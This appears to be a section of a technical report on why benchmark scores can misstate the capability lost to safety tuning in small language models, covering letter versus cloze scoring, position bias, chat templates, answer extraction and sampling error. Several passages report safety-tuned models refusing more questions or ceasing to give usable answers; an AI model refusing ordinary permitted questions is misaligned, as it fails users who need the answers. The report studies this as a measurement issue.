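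In 17 of the 26 models (65%, though not exactly the same ones), the combined probability of the four letters was practically zero. Khatun and Brown conclude that these models don't understand the task. That is probably true of most of them, but a low total doesn't prove it. One of the 17, the 7B model Zephyr, gave consistent answers when the order of the options changed. A model may tend to begin its answer with some other word, and the ranking of the four letters can then still carry information.

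Khatun and Brown describe all 26 models as small, but only four had fewer than 4 billion parameters. Three of those four failed every check. The fourth, OPT-IML 1.3B, kept choosing "yes" when the options changed position, so it could apparently connect a letter with its content, but it answered "yes" to almost everything. All 26 models date from 2023 or earlier.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured the letter preference directly. They call their method cloze testing, but they read the probabilities of the letters, which this report calls the letter format. They removed the question and replaced each option with the word "choice", so the models had nothing to base an answer on, and averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orders of the labels. All five models leaned towards A, possibly because "A" is also a common English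 word.

The same preference appeared in real MMLU scores. GPT-2 got nearly every question right when the answer was A and missed nearly all the others. Its score was 23.1%, which is also the average share of A in the answer key across MMLU's subjects. D's average share is 27.0%, so the earlier example, in which a model lost 4 points by switching letters, is close to the gap in MMLU's real answer key.

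To separate letter preference from knowledge, Moore and colleagues made four versions of MMLU, each with one letter that is never correct. GPT-2 scored 0.7% when A was never correct and about 33% on each of the other versions. The effect was smaller in better models but still large compared with a typical alignment tax. Mistral, a 7B model, scored 27.3% when A was never correct and 51.2% when D was never correct. Llama 3's scores ranged from 56.0% to 62.9% across the four versions. These tests used no solved examples, and including some might have weakened the preference.

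### The space before the letter

In the letter format, the tester must also choose whether to put the space that normally follows "Answer:" at the end of the prompt or attach it to the letter. Most models have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, so this small choice changes which probabilities are measured.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares them in 15 models. On MMLU without solved examples, every model scored higher with the space attached to the letter, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. These differences changed which model ranked first. The largest gap on any test was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text places this gap on HellaSwag, but its detailed scores show it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the model went from 63.3% to 75.0%.

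An effect of this size could reverse the sign of an alignment tax. With the space in the prompt, Gemma 3 4B scored 56.25% on MMLU before tuning and 57.43% after, a gain of 1.2 points. With the space attached to the letter, its score fell from 57.95% to 57.77%, a loss of 0.2 points. The tuned version also had a chat-style prompt, so tuning was not the only difference between the two versions. There is little direct evidence for smaller models. The only one in the study with 1 to 3 billion parameters, GPT-Neo 2.7B, scored about 24% either way, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing and left almost no room for a drop.

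Changing the wording of prompts has effects of similar size. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and some of the solved examples in their prompts but kept the format the same. Pythia-1B's cloze score on OpenBookQA ranged from 37.6% to 40.4%, and Gemma2-2B's letter score ranged from 67.0% to 68.8%. Gu and colleagues regard these scores as stable.

### What each format measures

If letters were simply the better format for any model that had learned to use them, the choice would be easy. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, show that it also depends on the test. They compared the formats in 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. These are the average scores without solved examples:

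| Test (chance level) | Letter | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (about 25%) | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (about 25%) | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (25%) | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag (25%) | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (50%) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande (50%) | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Letter answers scored higher on exam-style questions, and cloze scored higher on tasks that involve continuing a text, which is close to what pretraining teaches. Even a strong model can score near chance in the wrong format. The pretrained Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 78.2% on letter-format MMLU but 25.2% on letter-format HellaSwag. One solved example raised its HellaSwag score to 74.6%. Without examples, all six pretrained Llama and Mistral models scored between 25.1% and 25.3% on HellaSwag, and such close agreement suggests that they were giving the same letter almost every time.

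Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed format hides ability. They trained a classifier to choose a format for each question, and Llama 3.2 1B's HellaSwag score rose from 62.7% to 71.8%. However, the classifier's inputs include the position of the correct answer. If the model always gave the same letter, and the classifier picked the letter format whenever that letter was correct and cloze otherwise, the expected score would be 25 + 0.75 × 62.7, or 72.0%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88.3%, and the reported score is 88.4%. The gain therefore looks like the result of a letter preference and a leaked answer rather than hidden ability. The comparison of fixed formats in the table doesn't use the classifier, so this problem doesn't affect it.

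A letter score reflects what a model knows, its skill at comparing options and naming a letter, and its preference among the letters. If the model lacks that skill, the score doesn't measure knowledge. A cloze score reflects how well each option continues the text, which depends on both knowledge and style. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, where the right answer may lose because Shakespeare's English is less probable than a plainer sentence. Word association can also raise a cloze score. ARC-Easy consists of questions that at least one of Clark and colleagues' two simple programs could answer, so a model with a cloze score of 68% on it doesn't necessarily understand two thirds of school science.

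OLMES handles the disagreement by testing each model in both formats and keeping the higher score. This works for its purpose of comparing pretrained models, but it is risky for measuring an alignment tax. Suppose a model scores 34% with letters and 36% with cloze before tuning, and 40% and 35% afterwards. Keeping the higher score each time gives a gain of 4 points, from 36% with cloze to 40% with letters, even though the cloze score fell by a point.

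### Whether newer small models can use letters

Many small models can answer multiple-choice questions by letter. In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, again using five solved examples. Letter answers gave higher MMLU scores than cloze scoring for Qwen2-0.5B (45.3%), Zamba2-1.2B (44.7%), DCLM-1B (48.5%), Qwen2-1.5B (56.5%) and Gemma2-2B (53.3%). Cloze scoring gave higher MMLU scores for Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo-1B-0724, an updated OLMo-1B. On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, cloze scoring gave higher scores for every model with 3B parameters or fewer.

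Llama 3.2 1B shows how fragile the skill can be. Lee and colleagues tested its pretrained and tuned versions with different numbers of solved examples:

| Version and format | MMLU: 0 examples | 5 | 10 | ARC-Easy: 0 examples | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, letter | 42.3 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 67.4 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| Pretrained, cloze | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| Tuned, letter | 45.8 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
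| Tuned, cloze | 35.1 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 68.1 |

Adding solved examples to the prompt normally helps, and it did raise the pretrained model's cloze scores. But the model's letter score on ARC-Easy fell by almost 30 points as the number of examples grew from zero to ten. That drop cannot reflect a loss of science knowledge, since only the prompt changed. The tuned version's letter scores stayed nearly constant, so it handled the format much more reliably.

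The apparent effect of tuning therefore also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Easy with five examples, the tuned version was 28 points better than the pretrained one in the letter format and 2 points worse in the cloze format. With no examples, it was 8 points better in the letter format and 7 points better in the cloze format.

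## How safety tuning can change a test score without changing capability

Llama 3.2 1B's gain with letters and its loss with cloze can't both measure the change in what the model knows about science. Tuning can change the chance that the model is marked right on a question it knows ($s$ in the earlier formula for an expected score) or on one it doesn't know ($g$), and either change will look like a change in knowledge. This can happen in at least five ways, and an evaluator can check for each. Some tend to make a false loss appear, and others tend to hide a real one.

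### A shift in position preference

When a model answers with a letter, its choice depends on both the content of the options and its general bias toward particular letters. Suppose the content favours B over A by 0.3 in log-probability, and the letter bias favours A over B by 0.2. The model answers B. If tuning raises the bias toward A to 0.4, the model answers A, even though the content still favours B by 0.3. In small models, the content often has only a weak effect on the choice, so a small shift in letter bias can flip many answers.

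Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much the correct answer's position affects scores by running MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. A model with no position preference would score the same each time. Qwen3-1.7B's best and worst positions differed by 15.3 points without solved examples and by 56.9 points with five. The examples may have widened the gap because their own answers may not be spread evenly over the letters. Prompting the model to think step by step before answering shrank the gap to 5.1 points. Larger models usually had smaller gaps, but without examples the gap was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.1 for the 235B version.

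Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's preference for particular answer options. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that the training data affected the strength and direction of this preference in the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models. After training on answer letters, the 13B model leaned towards B on MMLU and away from B on a test of common-sense questions. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2's strong preference for C nearly disappeared after training on about 100 samples of US bar exam questions. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), by contrast, describes a tuned model that chose the last option almost every time. None of these experiments involved safety tuning, and two of the three trained on multiple-choice questions, which safety tuning may not use.

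Safety tuning can therefore push the score in either direction. If it strengthens the model's preference for a particular answer letter, the model chooses by letter on more questions and its score moves towards chance. Weakening the preference raises the score. Switching the preference to a different letter matters mainly when the correct answers are unevenly distributed among the letters.

The easiest way to check for a change in letter preference is to count how often the model picks each letter before and after tuning. A better check is to ask every question with its options in all cyclic orders. A four-option question then has four versions, each moving the options along by one place, so that every option appears once under every letter. A model that always answers A averages exactly 25% across these versions, whatever the answer key. A strong preference still lowers the score on questions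 the model could otherwise answer, so the letter counts are worth reporting too.

### Practice with the letter format

Developers often mix ordinary instructions into their safety data, and some of these may be multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. A model that learns this format will score higher without learning anything about the subjects being tested.

Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) show in *Fine-Tune on the Format First* how large this gain can be in a 1B model. They wanted useful scores from half-trained models, so they taught the format just before the test. They trained OLMo-1B for 1,000 steps (32,000 examples) to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, using questions from SciQ (school science), SWAG (choosing what happens next in a scene), or an equal mixture of the two. They then tested the model on up to 1,000 questions from each of several other benchmarks.

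| Test (chance level) | Letter, before | Letter, after SWAG only | Letter, after the mixture | Cloze, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (about 25%) | 24.7 | 35.3 | 57.9 | 46.1 |
| HellaSwag (25%) | 24.6 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 39.8 |
| OpenBookQA (25%) | 27.5 | 29.6 | 37.6 | 22.5 |
| Social IQa (33%) | 33.6 | 45.6 | 53.7 | 41.0 |
| PIQA (50%) | 51.6 | 57.3 | 62.4 | 73.4 |
| CopyColors (25%) | 31.0 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |

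CopyColors is a synthetic test that requires familiarity with the answer format but almost no knowledge. Before training on the mixture, the model scored 97% in the cloze format but near chance when answering with letters. After training, it made no mistakes. Three solved examples in the prompt did not work as a substitute for training, leaving the ARC-Easy letter score at 24.4%.

Learning the format probably explains only part of the 33-point rise on ARC-Easy. SciQ is also about school science, so training on it may have taught the model some facts or made it better at recalling them. SWAG contains no science lessons, and training on it raised ARC-Easy by only 10.6 points. But the SWAG-only model still got a third of the CopyColors questions wrong, so it hadn't fully learned the format, and format alone accounts for somewhere between 10.6 and 33 points of the gain.

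Bunn and colleagues argue that letter scores after format training are a better guide to ability than cloze scores, except on PIQA, but they did not adjust their cloze scores for length. With normalisation and five solved examples, Gu and colleagues reported a cloze score of 68.3% for OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, higher than any of the model's letter scores on that test.

In alignment-tax estimates, this error usually raises the tuned model's score. Tuning that teaches the test format can hide a real loss or make it look like a gain. The score can also fall because of format if the safety data contains only prose answers and the model gets worse at answering with letters. To check for either effect, an evaluator can give the models from before and after safety tuning the same short format training, then compare their scores. If the difference disappears, format probably caused it. The training questions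 should be unrelated to the subject of the test, and the comparison needs several seeds because the extra training adds random variation.

A lighter version doesn't change the model's parameters. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes training 10 small vectors that go into the model along with the prompt, for about 80 steps. In a 7B model, they amount to 0.0006% of the parameters. The vectors can hold very little knowledge, which makes the result easier to interpret. But they are trained on the benchmark's own training questions, so the method needs a benchmark that has a training set.

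### New probabilities for the answer texts

Cloze scoring avoids letters, but it depends on the probability of each option's text, and preference training works by changing the probabilities of texts. *BiasGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting biased language, gives the quantity that DPO minimises as

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

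Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The model in training is $\pi$, the model it started from is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because $L$ depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, training can reduce it while making both answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. The answers in preference data are usually whole sentences or paragraphs, so the formula does not control the probability of a bare phrase such as "iron" after "Answer:".

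In the earlier question about the Earth's core, the model gave "iron" a probability of 12% and "magma" 8%. If tuning halves both, "iron" still scores higher. But tuning might make short answers less likely by unequal amounts. If "iron" falls to 4% and "magma" to 5%, the model gets the cloze question wrong, even though it might still write "The Earth's core is mostly iron" when someone asks.

*Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) provides some evidence that cloze scores depend on the kind of text a model has been trained to produce. Sood and Savelka trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on the same 1,119 questions from ARC-Challenge. One copy learned to give the letter of the right answer, and another learned to continue the question with the right answer's text. On the test questions, with the same length adjustment, the first copy scored 43.1% in the cloze format and the second scored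 55.7%. The first copy scored 79.7% when it could answer with letters, so its lower cloze score doesn't show that it knew less science. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not preference training, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much DPO would change a cloze score.

The direction of this error is hard to predict. If tuning shifts the probabilities in a way unrelated to which option is right, the score tends to move towards chance. If tuning makes a style more probable and the correct options resemble that style, the score rises. An evaluator who has saved each option's probability can easily recalculate the cloze scores under several normalisations. Subtracting the probability an option has without the question is especially useful, because it cancels the model's general tendency to give a phrase high or low probability. For questions where the cloze answer changed,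 the evaluator can also ask the model to write an answer and check whether that changed too.

### A chat template on one side only

Developers usually train a chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special markers for where the user's and assistant's turns begin. A pretrained model was trained on little or no text in this layout, so an evaluator may test it on plain text and test the tuned model inside its template. The difference in scores then includes the effect of the template.

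In the invented scores below, the same two models produce three different results:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 41 | 38 |
| After tuning | 39 | 42 |

Tuning lowers the score by 2 points when both tests use plain text and raises it by 4 when both use the template. When the test uses plain text before tuning and the template after, the score rises by 1 point.

Using plain text for both models keeps the comparison consistent but may put the tuned model at a disadvantage. *Amuro and Char* (2024) tested fine-tuned models with prompts in the layout they were trained on, with plain instructions, and with bare inputs and outputs. Both of these models did worst with bare inputs and outputs. A plain-text test can therefore show a loss that users of the chat model would not notice.

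Testing in plain text can also hide a loss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety tuning for Qwen2.5-1.5B done entirely inside the official template, including an opening message that tells the model it is a helpful assistant. If the tuning makes the model more cautious mainly when the template's markers are present, a test without them will miss part of the effect. The best check is to test the model before and after tuning, both with and without the template, and report all four scores. The comparison is easier in studies that start from a finished chat model, because the template suits the model both before and after the additional safety tuning.

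### Written answers that a program can't read

Many evaluators let the model write its answer and use a program to find the letter or number in it. If the program can read a share $1-r$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $a$ of those, the score is

$$\text{score} = a\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on readable answers, $a$, is 40% both before and after tuning, but the share of unreadable answers rises from 1% to 6% because the model refuses more often or adds longer explanations to its answers. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the score falls from 39.6% to 37.6%, which looks like an alignment tax of 2 points.

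*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared such programs with human readers. Eight tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions, and four people read a sample of 1,000 outputs to find the answer each model intended. The table gives agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The last column gives the share of outputs in which a program that looks for set phrases, such as "The answer is C", found no answer.

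| What the prompt asked for | Phrase search: agreement | Letter probabilities: agreement | Phrase search: nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in any form | 90.7 | 74.7 | 5.5% |
| Reasoning, then an answer | 84.3 | not applicable | 8.2% |
| "Answer:" and a letter only | 97.9 | 94.1 | 0.6% |

Letter probabilities were the poorer guide to what the models wrote, especially when the models could answer freely. A tuned model may tend to open with a sentence of explanation, so comparing the probabilities of the four letters at the first token can select an answer that the model might not give after writing that sentence. A change in letter scores may therefore not reflect a change in the answers users receive.

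Strict prompts reduce the problem but can prevent a model from reasoning through its answer. On science and mathematics questions, answers that included reasoning scored higher on average than letter-only answers, even though the phrase search found nothing in 11.3% of the answers with reasoning.

A language model used to extract answers can make the opposite mistake and give credit for knowledge the tested model didn't show. Molfese and colleagues also tested two models built for this task. Both models agreed with people more often than the phrase search did, but when an output argued for one option and then named another, the better one detected the contradiction only 1.9% of the time. When an output had no clear answer, the models sometimes solved the question themselves.

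Safety tuning can change a test score because it trains models to refuse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 26 models on questions about cultural knowledge and found that alignment increased refusals without lowering accuracy on the questions the models did answer. This is consistent with the models still knowing the material, but a model that refuses mainly the hardest questions could stay accurate on the rest even if it had forgotten something. Whether to count a refusal as a lost capability depends on the purpose of the study. A refusal fails a user who needs the answer, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

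*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that training on safety examples alone reduced the MMLU scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B almost to zero. A model that had forgotten everything but still answered with a letter would score about 25% by chance. The near-zero scores suggest that the models had stopped giving answers the evaluation could count, and don't measure how much the models had forgotten.

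This error usually lowers the tuned model's score, but tuning can also raise the score by teaching the model to finish with a clear "Answer: C". *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that requires models to put the answer letter inside a special tag, acknowledges that its scores may reflect both regional knowledge and instruction-following learned after pretraining. An evaluator should report the share of unreadable answers before and after tuning, read a sample of them, and list refusals separately from wrong answers.

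### Eight small models under several scoring rules

The most detailed evidence that such errors can change a conclusion comes from Abbas and colleagues, whose formula for measured change appeared earlier. They studied quantization, so their results show that these errors occur in small models, but not how large they are after safety tuning.

The experiments used eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma and TinyLlama families. Each model answered the same questions at normal precision, at 8 bits and at 4 bits. The questions came from HaluEval, which tests whether a model chooses a correct answer over a made-up one, TruthfulQA, ARC-Easy, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The answers were scored under three cloze rules and in the letter format, with the options in their original order and then reversed.

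Some models chose answers almost entirely by position. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in reverse. Its cloze score was 47.6%, about what guessing would give with two options. TinyLlama preferred the second position, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in reverse. Across all models and tests, the models kept the same answer only 45% of the time when the options were reversed.

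Quantizing to 4 bits significantly changed the share of questions on which each of the eight models picked the first option. The share rose in five models and fell in three, by up to 11 points. On ARC-Easy alone, SmolLM2-360M's share rose by 59.5 points.

This helps explain the earlier SmolLM2-1.7B result, where the score changed by +9.8 or +0.8 points with cloze but by −13.6 with letters. The letter figure comes from the original order, in which every correct answer was listed first. Averaged over both orders, the change is −7.3 points, so the change in the reversed order was only about −1. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a weaker preference for the first position. The remaining disagreement with the cloze scores must have some other cause.

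To see whether this model was unusual, Abbas and colleagues compared cloze and letter results for 64 changes, one for each combination of eight models, two quantization levels and four question sets. If both formats measured the same effect, a model with a large loss in one should tend to have a large loss in the other, but the correlation was 0.10.

Random error alone would keep that figure below 1, so they estimated how high it could have been. They split each set of questions into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the changes in one half with those in the other. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for letters, and two measurements with these reliabilities can be expected to correlate at no more than about

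$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.84} \approx 0.77$$

The observed 0.10 is far below this ceiling. Position preference doesn't explain the whole gap, because the correlation was still only 0.13 after averaging the letter scores over all cyclic orders. The correlation may be low partly because the 64 changes include some from three models that score at chance on ARC-Easy with letters, and whose letter scores could hardly reflect a change in knowledge. The formats might agree better in models that can use letters well.

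Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for models this small, but their results show that one cloze rule isn't enough. Under the rule that averages over an option's tokens, ten changes were statistically significant, but only one of them was also significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules.

A yes/no test shows most clearly how a score can fall without a loss of ability. On BoolQ, 4-bit quantization lowered SmolLM2-135M's accuracy by 10.7 points. It also cut the share of questions the model answered with "yes" from 58% to 19%, though "yes" is correct for 62% of them. A model that answers at random at those two rates would score 51.9% and then 42.6%, so the shift away from "yes" would by itself lower accuracy by about 9 points. The model's ability to rank "yes" questions above "no" questions went from 0.517 to 0.553, where 0.5 is pure guessing, so it could barely do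 the task before quantization and was no worse at it afterwards.

An evaluator who weighs lost capability against added safety can get both numbers wrong, because safety scores have similar measurement problems. Evaluators often detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". In a sample that two people labelled by hand, one such program found a third of the refusals. It missed some because the model wrote a curly apostrophe and others because the refusal came after a long introduction. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both kinds, but without them the program still found only 60%. A corrected version of the program measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals from 4-bit quantization, compared with 3.6 points after adjustment for the human labels.

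### Evidence from safety-tuned small models

There is very little direct evidence of these errors in safety-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Published comparisons tend to give one score per benchmark. The literature lacks a study that scores one model of this size with both answer letters and cloze, before and after safety tuning, and tracks its position preference.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reports that safety tuning lowered the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-3B from 65.4% to 63.1% with SFT and to 64.6% with DPO. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options, the score fell from 1.5% to 0.4% with either method. The model may have lost some facts or become less willing to commit to an answer, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone. The original MMLU score was 40 points above chance, so the floor effect is not a concern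 there, but a small change in how the model uses answer letters could account for part of the drop.

*Bioalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to view biological solutions to problems more favourably, which the paper treats as relevant to safety. MMLU rose by 0.2 points and ARC-Easy by 1.3, while ARC-Challenge fell by 0.4. These small changes are reassuring, but opposite errors could cancel out, and the training was much narrower than teaching a model to refuse.

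### The invented model's MMLU scores

The invented 1.5B model fell from 27.4% to 25.9% on MMLU with letters, and from 35.2% to 35.0% with cloze. Each of the five errors could have contributed to this pattern under certain conditions:

| Possible cause | What would have to be true | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Position preference | Tuning moved about 38% of the model's answers from D to A, all of them guesses | Letter counts; all cyclic orders |
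| Skill with letters | The multiplier $s-g$ fell from about 0.18 to 0.07 | The same format training for both models |
| Answer-text probabilities | Cloze scoring hid a real loss because tuning happened to favour the correct texts | Other normalisations |
| Chat template | Only the tuned model had a template | Both models with and without it |
| Unreadable answers | The letters came from written answers, and the program missed 5.5% more of them after tuning | Share of unreadable answers |

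The 38% in the first row is calculated from the shares of A and D in MMLU's answer key, 23.1% and 27.0%. Moving 38% of guesses from D to A lowers the score by 0.38 × 3.9, or 1.5 points. Such a large shift would be obvious from the letter counts. The last row doesn't apply if the evaluator compared letter probabilities, as in the letter format used here.

A change in how the model uses letters explains the two results much better than real forgetting does. Judged by its cloze score, the model knew about 13.6% of the answers, but this knowledge raised its letter score by only 2.4 points, which gives the multiplier of 0.18. If that multiplier stayed the same, the model would have to lose 8.5 points of knowledge for its letter score to drop by 1.5 points. That loss should have lowered its cloze score by about 6.4 points, but the cloze score fell by only 0.2. Forgetting could still fit both results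 if tuning also raised the cloze score by some 6 points for unrelated reasons.

The 1.4-point drop on ARC-Challenge needs a separate explanation, since that test used cloze scoring, which doesn't involve answer letters. The tuning may have changed the probabilities the model assigns to the answer texts, or the model may have lost some science knowledge. The drop is only 16 questions, so it could also be due to chance.

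## Seed-to-seed variation and sampling error

The hypothetical 1.5B model got 16 fewer ARC-Challenge questions right after safety tuning. Chance could have caused that drop in several ways, and repeating an experiment usually tests only one of them.

### Where the randomness comes from

A test score has sampling error because the test contains a limited number of questions, and a different but equally good set would have given a slightly different score.

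The training seed changes the model itself, usually by changing the order of the training examples. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters. With LoRA, the seed also sets the adapters' starting values. Scores also vary between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the result depends on which checkpoint developers choose to test.

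Letter and cloze scoring add no further randomness, because the tester reads the probabilities directly. But a model that writes its answers often picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, without retraining them. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on two mathematics contests with only 30 and 40 questions. The gains reported for recent 1.5B models on the 30-question contest fell within the spread of scores for the model most of them started from.

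Repeating one step of an experiment measures only the variation from that step. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that testing retrained models on the same questions cannot reveal sampling error, because every run shares any luck in the choice of questions. This error matters for an alignment tax because researchers want to estimate the ability the questions test, not just performance on those particular questions.

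### The error from a limited set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a very large pool. If a model gets a share $p$ of $N$ questions right, the standard error of its score (the typical error due to the draw) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a score of 27% on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, this gives

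$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{1172}} = 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 24.5% to 29.5%, so this score can't be distinguished from guessing.

Near the guessing level, the floor effect described earlier makes the change in score small compared with the sampling error. The error itself isn't especially large there. On the same test, it is 1.5 points for a score of 50% and 1.2 points for a score of 80%.

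If the scores before and after tuning came from separate sets of questions, the error of their difference would be about 1.3 × √2, or 1.8 points. But the model answers the same questions before and after tuning, and a question that was hard before is usually hard afterwards. Only questions whose mark changes affect the difference. Let $b$ be the share that go from right to wrong and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right. The change in score is $c-b$, and its standard error is

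$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(c-b)^2}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{N}}$$

If 10% of the 1,172 answers on ARC-Challenge change between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the score difference is √(0.10/1172), or 0.92 percentage points. Switching from one wrong option to another doesn't count as a change, because the answer is still incorrect.

The 10% is an assumption that an evaluator should replace with a count of the marks that change. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to $p(1-p)$. At a score of 27%, that corresponds to about 20% of marks changing and an error of 1.3 points. A lightly tuned copy should differ from the original less than that, but some marks will probably change even when the average score barely moves. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*,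 Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model with well under a billion parameters, with five seeds. Its accuracy on BoolQ varied by only 0.24 points, but any two seeds gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average.

The standard error also determines how large a loss must be for a test to detect it reliably. At the usual 5% significance level, the measured change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test would detect a true loss of that size only half the time, because the measured change is as likely to fall below the true loss as above it. To be detected 90% of the time, known as 90% power, the true loss must be 3.24 standard errors (1.96 + 1.28). The next table assumes that 10% of marks change.

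| Test | Questions | Standard error of the change | Loss detectable with 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

To detect a 1-point loss under the same assumption, a test would need about 10,500 questions, nine times as many as ARC-Challenge has.

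These formulas can understate the error. On DROP, for example, many questions refer to the same passage, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this in tests of Anthropic models, the standard error of a DROP score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The formulas also rest on an approximation that works well for thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation estimates uncertainty poorly on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. GPQA Diamond and the 104-question Winograd test in the InstructGPT results are both that small.

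If a model writes its answers, asking it each question several times reduces the error. In one of Miller's worked examples, a 198-question test can detect a difference of 13.2 points with 80% power when each model answers each question once. With ten answers per question, it can detect a difference of 7.5 points. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions, and repeating them can't remove it.

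### Seeds in pretraining

Madaan and colleagues measured how much scores vary when only the initial seed changes. They pretrained ten 7B models on the same text in the same order, calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the models at each of 21 checkpoints, and averaged the results. The third column is the sampling error of a single score, which is their 95% interval divided by 1.96.

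| Test | Average final score | Sampling error | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter format | 25.9 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| PIQA | 76.9 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

In letter-format MMLU, the standard deviation across seeds was about one and a half times the standard error from sampling. Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval, but they are comparing one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors.

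The letter scores varied more than twice as much as the cloze scores, although the models and questions were the same. If each model had guessed independently on every question, the spread would have been about 0.37 points. The actual spread was 0.57 points, which suggests that many answers shifted together. A likely cause is that the models favored particular letters, which would affect their scores because MMLU's correct answers are unevenly distributed across the letters.

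At the final checkpoint, the spread was 0.49 points with letters and 0.12 with cloze. Madaan and colleagues divide the average score by this spread to get a signal-to-noise ratio of 52 for letters and 303 for cloze. But guessing alone would earn 25 points of the 25.9% letter score. If only the points above chance are counted, the ratio is below 2 for letters and about 100 for cloze. Scoring the probability of the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong, raises the published letter ratio to 348, but this ratio also includes the chance score. The average probability was 0.2511, and the part above 0.25 is only about one and a half times its spread.

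These seeds affected pretraining from scratch, whereas safety tuning starts from a finished model and usually changes it much less. The 0.57 is therefore a reason to be cautious about the letter format when scores are at chance, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for a tuning run.

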